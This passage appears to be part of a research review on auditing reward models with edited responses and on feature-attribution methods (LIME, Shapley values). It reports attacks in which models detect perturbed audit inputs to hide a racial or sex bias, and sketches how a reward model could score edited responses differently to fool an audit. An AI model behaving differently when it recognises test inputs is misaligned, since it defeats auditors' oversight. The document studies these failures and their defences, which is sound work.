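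In the ten scenarios of their Reward Auditor framework, Zang and colleagues put typos in users' prompts and style changes in responses. This makes more sense than putting typos in a chatbot's answers.

The framework also measures changes too small to flip a preference. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the gap between two scores into a probability, which it treats as the reward model's confidence in the better response. If the better response leads by 2 points before a perturbation and by 1 point afterwards, confidence falls from 88% to 73%, but accuracy stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed.

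Zang and colleagues use a paired permutation test to check whether such falls are systematic. For each pair of responses, they subtract the confidence after the perturbation from the confidence before it. If the perturbation has no systematic effect, a positive difference is as likely as a negative one of the same size. They therefore flip the signs of the differences at random many times. If these flips rarely produce an average fall as large as the real one, the real fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

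A large sample can make a trivial fall statistically significant, so they also calculate an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. They conclude that a reward model is unsuitable for a scenario only if the fall is statistically significant and *d* exceeds a margin that the user chooses. Requiring both is sensible, but *d* depends on the consistency of the falls as well as their size. If confidence falls by 2 percentage points on average with a standard deviation of 1, *d* is 2. If it falls by 10 points on average with a standard deviation of 30, *d* is only 0.33, although the average fall is five times as large. An auditor should therefore report the average fall as well.

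Testing many scenarios also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a reward model has no weakness in any of ten scenarios and the tests are independent, at least one test will still reach the usual 5% significance level about 40% of the time. Zang and colleagues correct for this with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses an audit reports.

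None of these statistics can show that the scenarios are realistic. The framework applies a function to an existing dataset to "simulate the conditions the model may face" in use. A significant result supports a conclusion about other text perturbed by the same function. It supports a conclusion about real users only if the function makes the same kinds of changes that they make, which the permutation test does not check.

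A perturbation's average effect in use also depends on how often it occurs. Suppose typos reduce confidence by 5 percentage points in an audit where every prompt contains them. If only one real prompt in ten has such typos, the average reduction in use is half a point. To justify the phrase "real-world", an auditor could count the errors of each type in a sample of real prompts and set the perturbations to match. They could do the same for style with a sample of the policy's responses.

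Zang and colleagues also report that the risks they measure affect downstream alignment performance. This makes the audit more useful, but it is only indirect evidence that the test responses are realistic. A generally weak reward model may handle artificial typos badly and also train a policy badly, even if the policy never produces anything like the test responses.

### Attribute rewrites by a language model

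Asking a language model to rewrite a response usually produces more ordinary text than applying a fixed rule. Jiang and colleagues take two responses that a reward model has already scored and ask GPT-4o to list the words in each that relate to each of their 15 attributes. GPT-4o then rewrites each response once per attribute, concentrating its changes around those words, which produces 30 edited responses per comparison. It makes the higher-scoring response worse and the lower-scoring response better.

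They call an edit a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's preference between the two responses, and a semifactual if it doesn't. This use of "counterfactual" is narrower than in "counterfactual pair". In one example, the prompt asks for advice about school exams. When the rewriter makes the better response vague, its score drops but stays above the other response's, so the edit is a semifactual. When the rewriter makes it encourage cheating, its score drops below the other response's, so the edit is a counterfactual.

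Jiang and colleagues' method found at least one counterfactual for both responses in 69% of comparisons in the harmlessness data, 80% in the helpfulness data and 33% in HelpSteer2. Two simpler methods, an older editing tool called Polyjuice and a plain request to GPT-4o for random changes, never exceeded 26%. The main reason is that random changes rarely turn a poor response into a better one, which is what the two-step prompt is written to produce.

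High coverage helps explain a reward model's preferences, but it can make the edited responses less realistic. An edit that encourages cheating is more likely to reverse a preference than one that makes the advice slightly less careful, but the slightly less careful advice is much closer to what a chatbot might write. The researchers wanted edits that were grammatical, close to the original, varied, and a mix of counterfactuals and semifactuals. A set of edits can meet all four requirements and still include responses that no policy would write.

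Their follow-up to the rude refusals is a good example. Many responses in the harmlessness data deflect a question with a phrase like "What do you mean?" When asked to make these responses less appropriate, GPT-4o often inserted "the hell". The researchers tested five reward models on 110 such pairs, and the ruder version scored higher in 15% to 75% of them, depending on the model. The two larger and more recent models did best, at 15% and 30%. Preferring the ruder version is a real defect and easy to test for, but a well-trained policy would rarely trigger it.

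In RewardExplainer, from He and colleagues, a small language model reads two scored responses and proposes specific reasons for the difference in score, rather than choosing from a fixed list of attributes. One such reason is "Restates the original equation before solving it." To test each reason, a rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. He and colleagues first trained the small model on explanations written by GPT-4o, then trained it further to favour explanations that had passed both tests.

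For each of three reward models, the evaluation covered three explanations for each of 300 new pairs of responses. The share that passed both tests was 38–48% for the fully trained explainers, 35–38% for GPT-4o without further training, and 19–23% for an adaptation of the method from Jiang and colleagues, in which GPT-4o picked three of the 15 attributes for each pair. The extra training helped, but most explanations from even the best explainer failed at least one test.

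The tests are also fairly lenient. Any rise after an addition counts as a pass, even one of 0.01, and so does any fall after a removal. If edits moved the score up or down at random, an explanation would pass both tests 25% of the time. Oddly, the adapted attribute method did worse than this. Only 25–30% of its additions raised the score, so some of the failures probably occurred because the rewriter couldn't apply the attribute to the response at all.

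To check the quality of the edits, He and colleagues had two language models rate them on a scale of 1 to 10, using 50 pairs of responses. The average ratings were between 9.2 and 9.6, compared with 1.8 to 4.2 for random changes. One of the two judges, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits, but the other gave similar ratings. An edit earned a high rating if it made the intended change and left everything else alone. The judges did not rate whether a policy might have written the edited response.

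Leaving the rest of a response unchanged can make it less realistic. When adding a feature, the rewriter is instructed not to fix mistakes or otherwise improve the response, so a good feature can end up in a bad answer, as in the cattle example. In another example, a user asks whether a MacBook has three legs or four, and the lower-scoring response answers four. The rewriter was told to add a description of the object's physical structure, and the score rose by 5.7 points. Removing such a description from the better response lowered its score by only 0.7. An accurate description of a laptop conflicts with the claim that it has four legs, so the addition probably either made the response contradict itself or corrected the mistake. In either case, the 5.7 points would not measure the effect of the description alone.

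He and colleagues identified behaviours that seemed to raise scores without improving responses, such as padding and unnecessarily formal language, and had GPT-4o add them to rejected responses. They then trained three reward models to keep scoring the better responses higher. On a benchmark of reward hacking, the models improved by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced much of the same improvement, so the edited responses contributed only about 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points. These gains are some evidence that the edits are useful as training data, but weak evidence that the individual effect sizes are right.

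Any language model that rewrites a response can also make unrequested changes. RATE rewrites each response twice to try to cancel them out.

### Small edits and realistic edits

Most of the evidence these researchers offer concerns how close an edited response is to its original. Wu and colleagues set a minimum similarity for three of their transformations, Jiang and colleagues measured distances, and He and colleagues had judges reward minimal changes. Closeness helps isolate an attribute, because a smaller edit is less likely to change something else. But even a small edit can make a realistic response unrealistic.

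The reason is clear from how a language model assigns probability to a response. It multiplies together the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

One very improbable token is enough to make a whole response very improbable. Suppose a policy gives the ordinary word "ocean" a probability of 0.5 at some point in a response, and gives the first token of "ocean" with a Cyrillic "о" a probability of one in ten million. Replacing that one letter makes the response at least five million times less probable, if the rest of the response stays equally likely, even though the two versions look identical on a screen. A good paraphrase may change nearly every word, but the response stays about as probable if each new word is about as likely as the one it replaced.

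The accuracy figures are consistent with this account. Replacing letters with look-alikes lowered most of the reward models' accuracy by 20 to 39 points, although a human reader would see no change. In nearly every case, this drop was at least twice as large as the drop from paraphrasing. The figures do not prove the account, because a reward model may fail on an input for reasons unrelated to how rare the input is.

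Fluent responses can also be unrealistic. A capable policy would almost never write "Water boils at 900 °C at sea level", even though the sentence is fluent and differs by only one character from one that chatbots often write.

Two ordinary responses can be very different. If someone asks a policy twice for birthday party ideas, the two answers may have few sentences in common, yet both are realistic because the policy wrote them. If an auditor required every test response to be as close to its original as an edit usually is, they would reject the second answer.

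Different measures of closeness can rank the same edits differently. On the helpfulness data, the edits from Jiang and colleagues changed more words than Polyjuice's did (a distance of 0.61 against 0.48) but stayed closer in meaning (0.28 against 0.40). With a stricter prompt that let GPT-4o change only the words it had listed, the edits were smaller and reversed fewer preferences. The researchers chose the looser prompt as the best balance between closeness, variety and coverage. Nobody tested which prompt produced responses more like a policy's own. It could be either, because the stricter prompt leads to smaller edits but may prevent GPT-4o from adjusting the rest of the response to fit them.

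An auditor should therefore compare each edited response with its original and report how well the edit isolates the attribute. The auditor should separately compare the edited responses with a policy's responses to the same prompts and report how realistic the edited ones are.

| Audit | Likely departure from a policy's responses | Evidence of realism |
|---|---|---|
| Every token as a response (Christian and colleagues) | Extreme for code and word fragments; small for sensible one-word answers | The prompt asks for one word; the researchers call the validity of their findings outside the test uncertain |
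| Strings found by search (Christian and colleagues) | Large; many are ungrammatical | None offered |
| Templates and targeted changes (Wu and colleagues) | Large for misleading code comments; small for exchanged answer formats in mathematics | The design aims to preserve meaning or ranking, which is a different property |
| Simulated noise and paraphrases (Wu and colleagues) | Large for typos and look-alike letters in responses; probably small for paraphrases | Minimum similarity for three transformations; small manual checks |
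| Reward Auditor scenarios (Zang and colleagues) | Depends on whether the type and rate of each perturbation match real use | The scenarios aim to simulate real use; the permutation test cannot confirm that they do |
| Rewrites along 15 attributes (Jiang and colleagues) | Usually fluent, but sometimes extreme, such as refusals that insult the user | Distance from the original response |
| Behaviours added and removed (He and colleagues) | Usually fluent, but can attach good features to bad answers | Two language models' ratings of how minimal and well targeted the edits to 50 pairs were |

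## How explanations built on unrealistic inputs mislead and can be gamed

Many of the edited responses above are probably unlike anything a policy writes, which supports the first premise of the argument against them. The second premise is that a model behaves differently on such inputs. Much of the evidence for this comes from feature attribution, which divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input, such as the words in a text or the fields in a loan application. Like perturbation audits, attribution methods usually change or remove parts of the input and observe the output. The resulting inputs are unrealistic, or "off-manifold" in the attribution literature.

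### How LIME and Shapley values assign credit

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one prediction at a time. To explain a prediction about a text, it makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output by adding up a weight for each word still present. These weights are the explanation. LIME chooses them to minimise

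$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where *f(z)* is the model's output for copy *z*, *g(z)* is the formula's prediction, and *π* gives more influence to copies that resemble the original text *x*.

LIME can find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one post, LIME gave large weights to words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". The training data support this explanation, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME's copies of the post had words missing, but the broken grammar couldn't affect this classifier because it used only single words as input.

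Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. Each player's share is the amount that the earnings rise when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, write the share of player *i* in a team *N* of *n* players as

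$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *S* is the group that has already joined and *v(S)* is what that group earns. In feature attribution, the features are the players, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. But most models need a complete input, so something has to fill the gaps. With marginal replacement, the value function is

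$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

and with conditional sampling it is

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Marginal replacement and conditional sampling both keep the known values *x*<sub>S</sub> and fill in the others from another case, *x′*. Marginal replacement chooses *x′* at random, whether or not its values fit the known ones. Conditional sampling chooses *x′* only from cases that match the known values, which is easy in a small example but hard for text. SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, normally uses marginal replacement.

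### A worked example

Suppose that features A and B always occur together. Half of all real inputs have both and half have neither.

| Input | Share of real inputs | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 1 |
| Neither | 50% | 0 |
| A only | 0% | 5 |
| B only | 0% | −4 |

We want to explain the output of 1 for an input with both features. If only A is known, marginal replacement fills in B as present half the time and absent half the time, so the average output is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. Conditional sampling always fills in B as present, because A never occurs without it, so the output is 1.

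| Known features | Value under marginal replacement | Value under conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | −1.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal replacement, A raises the value from 0.5 to 3 if it joins first, and from −1.5 to 1 if it joins second. The gain is 2.5 either way, so that is A's share. The same calculation gives B a share of −2. Under conditional sampling, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

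The two shares add up to 0.5 under both methods, the gap between this output and the average output. But marginal replacement splits that gap into a strong positive effect and a strong negative effect that nearly cancel, and neither effect appears on any real input. The large shares come entirely from the outputs of 5 and −4, on inputs that never occur.

If we replace those two outputs with *p* for A alone and *q* for B alone, marginal replacement gives A a share of (1 + *p* − *q*)/4 and B a share of (1 + *q* − *p*)/4. Setting *p* to 0 and *q* to 1 gives A no credit, and swapping the two values gives B none. The model's output on every real input stays the same, so anyone who controls its outputs on impossible inputs can give A whatever share they like.

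Conditional sampling gives both features 0.25 in all these cases, even when the model's formula doesn't contain A. Some researchers consider this a fault, and it is one reason to defend marginal replacement.

The same thing can happen in a perturbation audit. Suppose a policy always apologises when it refuses and never otherwise. An auditor who deletes the apology from a refusal sees the score rise from 1 to 5 and concludes that apologising lowers the score by four points. In best-of-N sampling from this policy, that penalty would never affect which response wins.

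### Errors without any intent to deceive

Models trained in the ordinary way can also give misleading outputs on inputs that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a dataset among the rows and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Shuffling is a form of marginal replacement. In data that record sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling the pregnancy column marks men as pregnant as often as women.

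They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so the right ranking of the features was known. Five of the features had a weight of 1, and two of those five were correlated at 0.9 in one version of the data and independent in another. Random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the features correctly when the two were independent. When they were correlated, linear regression still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three features of equal weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

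To explain the error, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler case with two correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. The training data lay in a narrow diagonal band, but shuffling spread the test points over the whole square. A random forest predicts by averaging training examples that its rules group together. In the empty corners, those examples came from distant parts of the band, so the prediction also changed with the irrelevant feature. Neural networks failed differently, with predictions from 100 networks varying much more away from the training data than near it. Linear regression continues the same flat surface everywhere, which happened to be right in this simulation.

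The error therefore required both unrealistic inputs and a model flexible enough to fit the data well but still go wrong elsewhere. More training data removed the error when the correlation was weak but not when it was strong, presumably because most of the additional examples fell in the same band.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Their random forest again exaggerated the importance of the correlated pair, but their neural network gave the pair about the same importance as when the features were independent. The size of the error depends on the model as well as the inputs.

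They also found a failure on real data. They trained a linear regression that included products of pairs of features to predict house prices in Boston, and it explained about 92% of the variation in prices it had not seen in training. One house had a price of 8.8, on a scale where the average was 22.5, and the model predicted 6.0. SHAP attributed 448 points of that prediction to the property tax rate. The calculation had relied on artificial houses with predicted prices as low as −1,000, a problem that checking the model's accuracy on real houses would not have revealed.

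For the same regression, shuffling gave a zoning variable an importance of about 220, the highest of any feature. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to more plausible values, the importance fell to 0.72 with one method and 54 with another. Because the two results differ so much, an auditor can't assume either is correct just because its method avoids the strangest inputs. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected by extrapolation.

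Such a drop isn't all error, because restricting the values also changes what importance measures. In the simulation, the researchers could calculate importance from the true formula, which is correct for every input. The importance of each correlated feature is 0.167 with ordinary shuffling but falls to 0.033 with conditional sampling, because each feature mostly repeats information that the other provides. An auditor therefore can't use the difference between the two methods to measure how badly the model extrapolates.

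Frye and colleagues avoided this ambiguity with a task in which the right explanation was known. They generated data with 20 features. In normal cases, all 20 were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest, so these five should receive the most credit for the outlier label. The detector was 100% accurate. But under marginal replacement, the five highest shares of credit went to the wrong features in a quarter of explanations when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors. Marginal replacement created new outliers by combining values from the two kinds of normal case, and the explanations partly described those new outliers.

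### Text reduced to nonsense

Language models also give confident answers to broken inputs. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that seemed to matter least to a model's answer, as long as the answer stayed the same. One question about a passage was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When only "did" remained of the question, the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence had risen from 78% to 91%.

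The study tested models on reading comprehension, on questions about pictures, and on judging how one sentence relates to another. The shortened inputs averaged about two words in each task. People who saw the shortened questions scored 32 on reading comprehension and 41% on pictures, compared with 81 and 76% for people who saw the originals. Given a choice between a shortened input and one with words deleted at random, people preferred each about half the time.

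Unrealistic inputs can mislead a common test that measures a word's importance by deleting it. In one example, a passage gave the places where two American football teams, the Broncos and the Panthers, had practised for the Super Bowl. Deleting "Broncos" from a question about where that team had practised made it impossible to tell which team the question was about. The model's confidence hardly changed, so the test rated the team's name as the least important word.

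Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the test, since the model was insensitive to the deletion. But the name may still matter in ordinary questions. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would make a natural question with a different answer. If the model got both questions right, the name would be affecting its answers despite the low rating.

The researchers attribute the problem to overconfidence, because the models had been trained to give confident answers to complete questions but never to be uncertain about nonsense. When they trained the models to be uncertain about shortened inputs, the reading comprehension score on ordinary questions barely changed, from 77.4 to 78.0. But fewer words could be removed before the answer changed, and the average length of the shortened questions rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. Models that performed similarly on ordinary text could therefore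 still behave differently when words were missing.

### Hiding a bias from an explanation

If ordinary training only loosely determines how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, a dishonest developer can choose that behaviour. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that a model can use race to make decisions about real people and still appear harmless when explained with LIME or SHAP. The model uses race when an input looks real, and an irrelevant feature when the input looks like a perturbed one generated by LIME or SHAP. Since both methods rely mostly on perturbed inputs, they assign importance to the irrelevant feature.

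The researchers used three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, labelled by whether they are at high risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. For each dataset, they started with a model that decided purely by a sensitive feature, so the correct explanation was known. The feature was race in the first two datasets and sex in the third. They then made versions of the model that hid the bias from LIME or from SHAP.

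| Dataset | Cases where the harmless feature displaced the sensitive one in LIME | The same in SHAP | Agreement with the original biased model on real cases (version for LIME / version for SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% / 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% / 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% / 80% |

LIME was almost completely deceived. In one COMPAS case, the weight LIME gave to race went from −0.42 to zero, and the irrelevant feature received 0.42. The changes that deceived SHAP also made the model disagree with the original biased model on up to a quarter of real cases. SHAP was harder to deceive when the model used two irrelevant features together. The attack then removed the sensitive feature from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases.

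When Slack and colleagues plotted COMPAS records alongside LIME's variants of them, the two groups were distributed very differently. This casts doubt on Hooker and Mentch's earlier claim that LIME avoids extrapolation because it examines a model's behaviour close to real data. Like an edited response, a variant can be close to its original and still be easy to recognise as a variant.

The most informative experiment by Slack and colleagues varied how well the model could recognise perturbed cases. They measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses perturbed cases or mistakes real ones for perturbed. When recognition was poor, LIME and SHAP both correctly identified race as the most important feature. LIME began to fail badly once the F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and hiding race from it completely required very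 accurate recognition. Because only recognition changed, this is strong evidence that the deception worked by exploiting unrealistic inputs.

The deception also depended on knowing which explanation method the auditor would use. Models made to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, and models made to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

Frye and colleagues hid a model's dependence on sex without needing the model to recognise perturbed cases. The model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further to reduce its direct use of the column for sex, and its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people. The share of credit given to sex fell to zero under marginal replacement but stayed about the same under conditional sampling. The dependence could be hidden this way because other columns contain much of the same information. People may disagree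 about whether the retrained model "uses" sex, but it would affect applicants in nearly the same way as the original.

### Counterfactual explanations and defences

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. Auditors can compare the size of this change between groups to look for discrimination. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that pass this comparison but let one group gain acceptance with a much smaller change if its data is first adjusted slightly. In one example, the adjustment added half a year to a man's age.

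*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) reports the average change needed for each group in the crime data. With one search method, it was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other group, which looks fair. After the adjustment, the other group's figure fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what it had been. With three other search methods, that figure fell by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.5.

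These results are weaker evidence against unrealistic inputs than the LIME results are, because a man who is half a year older is a realistic input. The manipulation works because the search for the smallest change can reach different answers from nearly identical starting points. More realistic inputs alone would not prevent this, or stop someone from choosing a convenient explanation when several are valid, a problem that *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines.

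Several defences against the LIME and SHAP attack work by making the inputs more realistic. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) compares the model's decision on each perturbed case with its decisions on the most similar real cases. If many of these decisions disagree, the model may be treating perturbed cases differently from real ones. The defence then discards the suspicious cases and generates replacements. One COMPAS attack lowered the correlation between LIME's ranking and the features the model really used from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence restored it to 0.31.

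Detecting an attack was harder with LIME than with SHAP. When the auditor used SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 on the suspicion score separated honest from dishonest models, but with LIME only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did. LIME's perturbed cases were so strange that honest models also behaved inconsistently on them. An auditor using LIME who had to choose a threshold in advance could easily accuse an honest developer or miss a dishonest one.

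In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the COMPAS results almost exactly and tried a simpler defence, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination kept detecting the bias until the F1 score for recognising perturbed cases reached about 0.75, and then failed more gradually than LIME. However, they tested it only against models made to deceive LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need an attack on the combination. Multiplication also loses information, because two negative scores give a positive product. The method still relies on the same unrealistic inputs, so it keeps the weakness that the attack exploits.

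### Whether the results apply to reward models

Someone who wanted to game a perturbation audit would need a reward model that scores recognisably edited responses differently. Suppose it adds two points for flattery in ordinary responses and nothing in those it classifies as edited. An auditor adds flattery to unedited responses, and the reward model classifies 80% of the results as edited. The measured effect is 0.4 points, a fifth of the real one. The policy's flattering responses still get an average bonus of 1.9 points even if the reward model misclassifies 5% of them as edited.

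A reward model could plausibly recognise rewritten text by the rewriter's verbal habits. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour the styles of particular language models, which suggests that they already respond to such habits. But none of the gaming experiments above involved a reward model. They used tables of data about people or communities, and the perturbed cases for LIME and SHAP were made by adding random noise or combining values from different rows. A fluent rewrite is probably harder to recognise, especially if the reward model was never trained on that rewriter's work. The experiments therefore show that the deception is possible in principle, but not how well it would work against a good rewriter.

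A developer who audits a reward model to improve it has little reason to cheat, but may have more if the audit has to satisfy a customer or regulator. The attacks on LIME and SHAP worked best against the method they targeted, so an outside auditor could make cheating harder by not announcing which rewriter they will use.

Accidental sensitivity to edited text is the more immediate concern, because it can arise without dishonesty. If a reward model's training comparisons contain no refusals that insult the user, training does little to directly constrain how the model scores them. The scores then depend on what the model has learned from other text, which may or may not carry over correctly. Nobody intended the errors made by the forests in the simulations or by the question-answering models that were confident about nonsense.

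Attempts to fix a bias could also accidentally produce something close to gaming. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to give low scores to rejected responses that a rewriter has padded, much as He and colleagues did. The reward model could learn to penalise padding in general or only that rewriter's way of padding. Either would fit the training data and pass an audit that used the same rewriter, but in the second case the reward model would still reward padding in the policy's own responses. Testing with a different rewriter would help distinguish the two cases, and testing on natural responses would help more.

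Errors may be smaller in reward models than in the worst cases above, because most reward models start as language models trained on a huge variety of text, and a paragraph with one sentence changed is much less strange than the single word "did". *Generalization Analogies* found that reward models performed well under some extreme shifts. But the house-price results show that one model can fail badly on a dataset where another is barely affected, so auditors have to measure the error for each reward model.

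Using many edited responses does not remove the problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove that a single counterfactual explanation reveals very little about a complex model unless there is a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change. An average over many pairs of original and edited responses is more useful, even if the scores change abruptly, but it describes only the population from which the auditor drew the pairs.

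An inexpensive check would be to train several reward models on the same data with different random starting points and compare the effects an audit finds in each. If the models agree on natural pairs but disagree on edited ones, the training data probably did not determine how to score the edited text. The neural networks in Hooker and Mentch's simulation showed this pattern. Agreement would be less conclusive, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of their shortened inputs to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81% of the time.

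## When testing a model on unrealistic inputs is justified

The failures above are a good reason to keep test inputs realistic. But some researchers argue that explaining a model requires unrealistic inputs, because methods that avoid them can give credit to features the model doesn't use.

### A model that uses only one feature

In the earlier example, features A and B always occurred together, and half of all real inputs had both. Suppose a new model outputs 1 if A is present and 0 otherwise, regardless of B. For an input with both features, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average output.

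| Known features | Value under marginal replacement | Value under conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Marginal replacement gives A the full 0.5 and B nothing. Conditional sampling gives each 0.25, because learning that B is present also reveals that A is. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue that conditional sampling is the wrong way to explain a model.

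Their argument separates the features of a real person or object from the inputs of the model. In the world, A and B may be inseparable, but anyone can enter A without B into a computer and read the output. To learn what an input does, they would set it to a chosen value and leave the other inputs as they usually are. In the notation of causal inference, "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed:

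$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the value function for marginal replacement. Conditional sampling uses the model output we would expect after merely observing a feature, so it mixes the feature's effect with the effects of whatever accompanies it. Auditors edit responses to avoid the same confounding.

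Janzing and colleagues also tested both methods on linear models, where marginal replacement had smaller errors. This is weak evidence because they defined the correct credit for a feature as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly what marginal replacement calculates for a linear model. Linear models also extrapolate smoothly, so the tests couldn't reveal the failures that Hooker and Mentch found in random forests and neural networks.

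In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call the underlying principle Dummy, meaning that a feature the model never uses should get no credit. They trained a linear model on data from 442 patients to predict the progress of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten available measurements. Conditional sampling also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor using this method to check whether the model uses age could wrongly conclude that it does.

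They also describe a practical problem. If no two patients have exactly the same blood pressure, a patient's blood pressure identifies the patient and therefore determines the model's output. If the same is true of every other measurement, all ten measurements get equal credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. An auditor can average over similar patients instead, but the results then depend on how similar patients must be to be included.

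### True to the model or true to the data

Marginal replacement is right for finding out how the output would change if only one input were altered, while conditional sampling is right for finding out how much a feature helps to predict the output on real inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither is better in general, and illustrate each with an application.

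Their example for marginal replacement is a rejected loan applicant who wants to lower their predicted risk of default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, changed up to ten of them to the average, one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the rankings from marginal replacement, because changing a number the model doesn't use has no effect. However, the test also changed features without regard to the others, and the model was a logistic regression, which extrapolates smoothly. The result might not hold for a more flexible model, or for applicants whose other features change when their income does.

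Their example for conditional sampling is a biologist looking for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real gene measurements, simulated a response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional sampling recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes the regression had dropped. But marginal replacement did about as well after they switched to a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that regression took seconds, while the calculations for conditional sampling took six hours.

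Frye and colleagues, who favour conditional sampling, reply that two models with the same outputs on all real inputs should get the same explanation. A model that used only B would make the same decisions as the A-only model, yet marginal replacement would give B all the credit. Developers can exploit this to hide a model's dependence on sex, as in the experiment with census data.

To check what conditional credit measures, they also used survey data on ten other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD, training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten. Each drug's credit for improving accuracy across these models agreed with its credit under conditional sampling. This supports using conditional sampling to study what information a feature carries, rather than how a particular model uses it.

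Frye and colleagues also object that marginal replacement isn't even a controlled test of a model's formula, because a complex model can behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data. This objection is only partly convincing. If a neural network outputs 5 for an impossible input, that is a fact about the network, but it would be a mistake to treat it as something the network learned about real cases.

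Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) reject both methods in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, calling the choice a catch-22. Marginal replacement relies on outputs that may be irrelevant to real inputs, while credit under conditional sampling depends on which features the auditor lists. In the A-only example, adding a third feature C that always accompanies A and B would cut A's credit from 0.25 to 0.17, although the model doesn't use C either.

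*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which features cause which to separate a feature's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other features. When auditing text, if a longer answer needs more headings, an auditor can either count the extra headings as part of the effect of length or hold the number of headings fixed.

In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) defends marginal replacement more strongly. He argues that conditional sampling treats correlation as causation, whereas the failures of marginal replacement are practical problems caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation. He may be right in theory, but a practical problem can still ruin an explanation, as it did for the Boston house prices.

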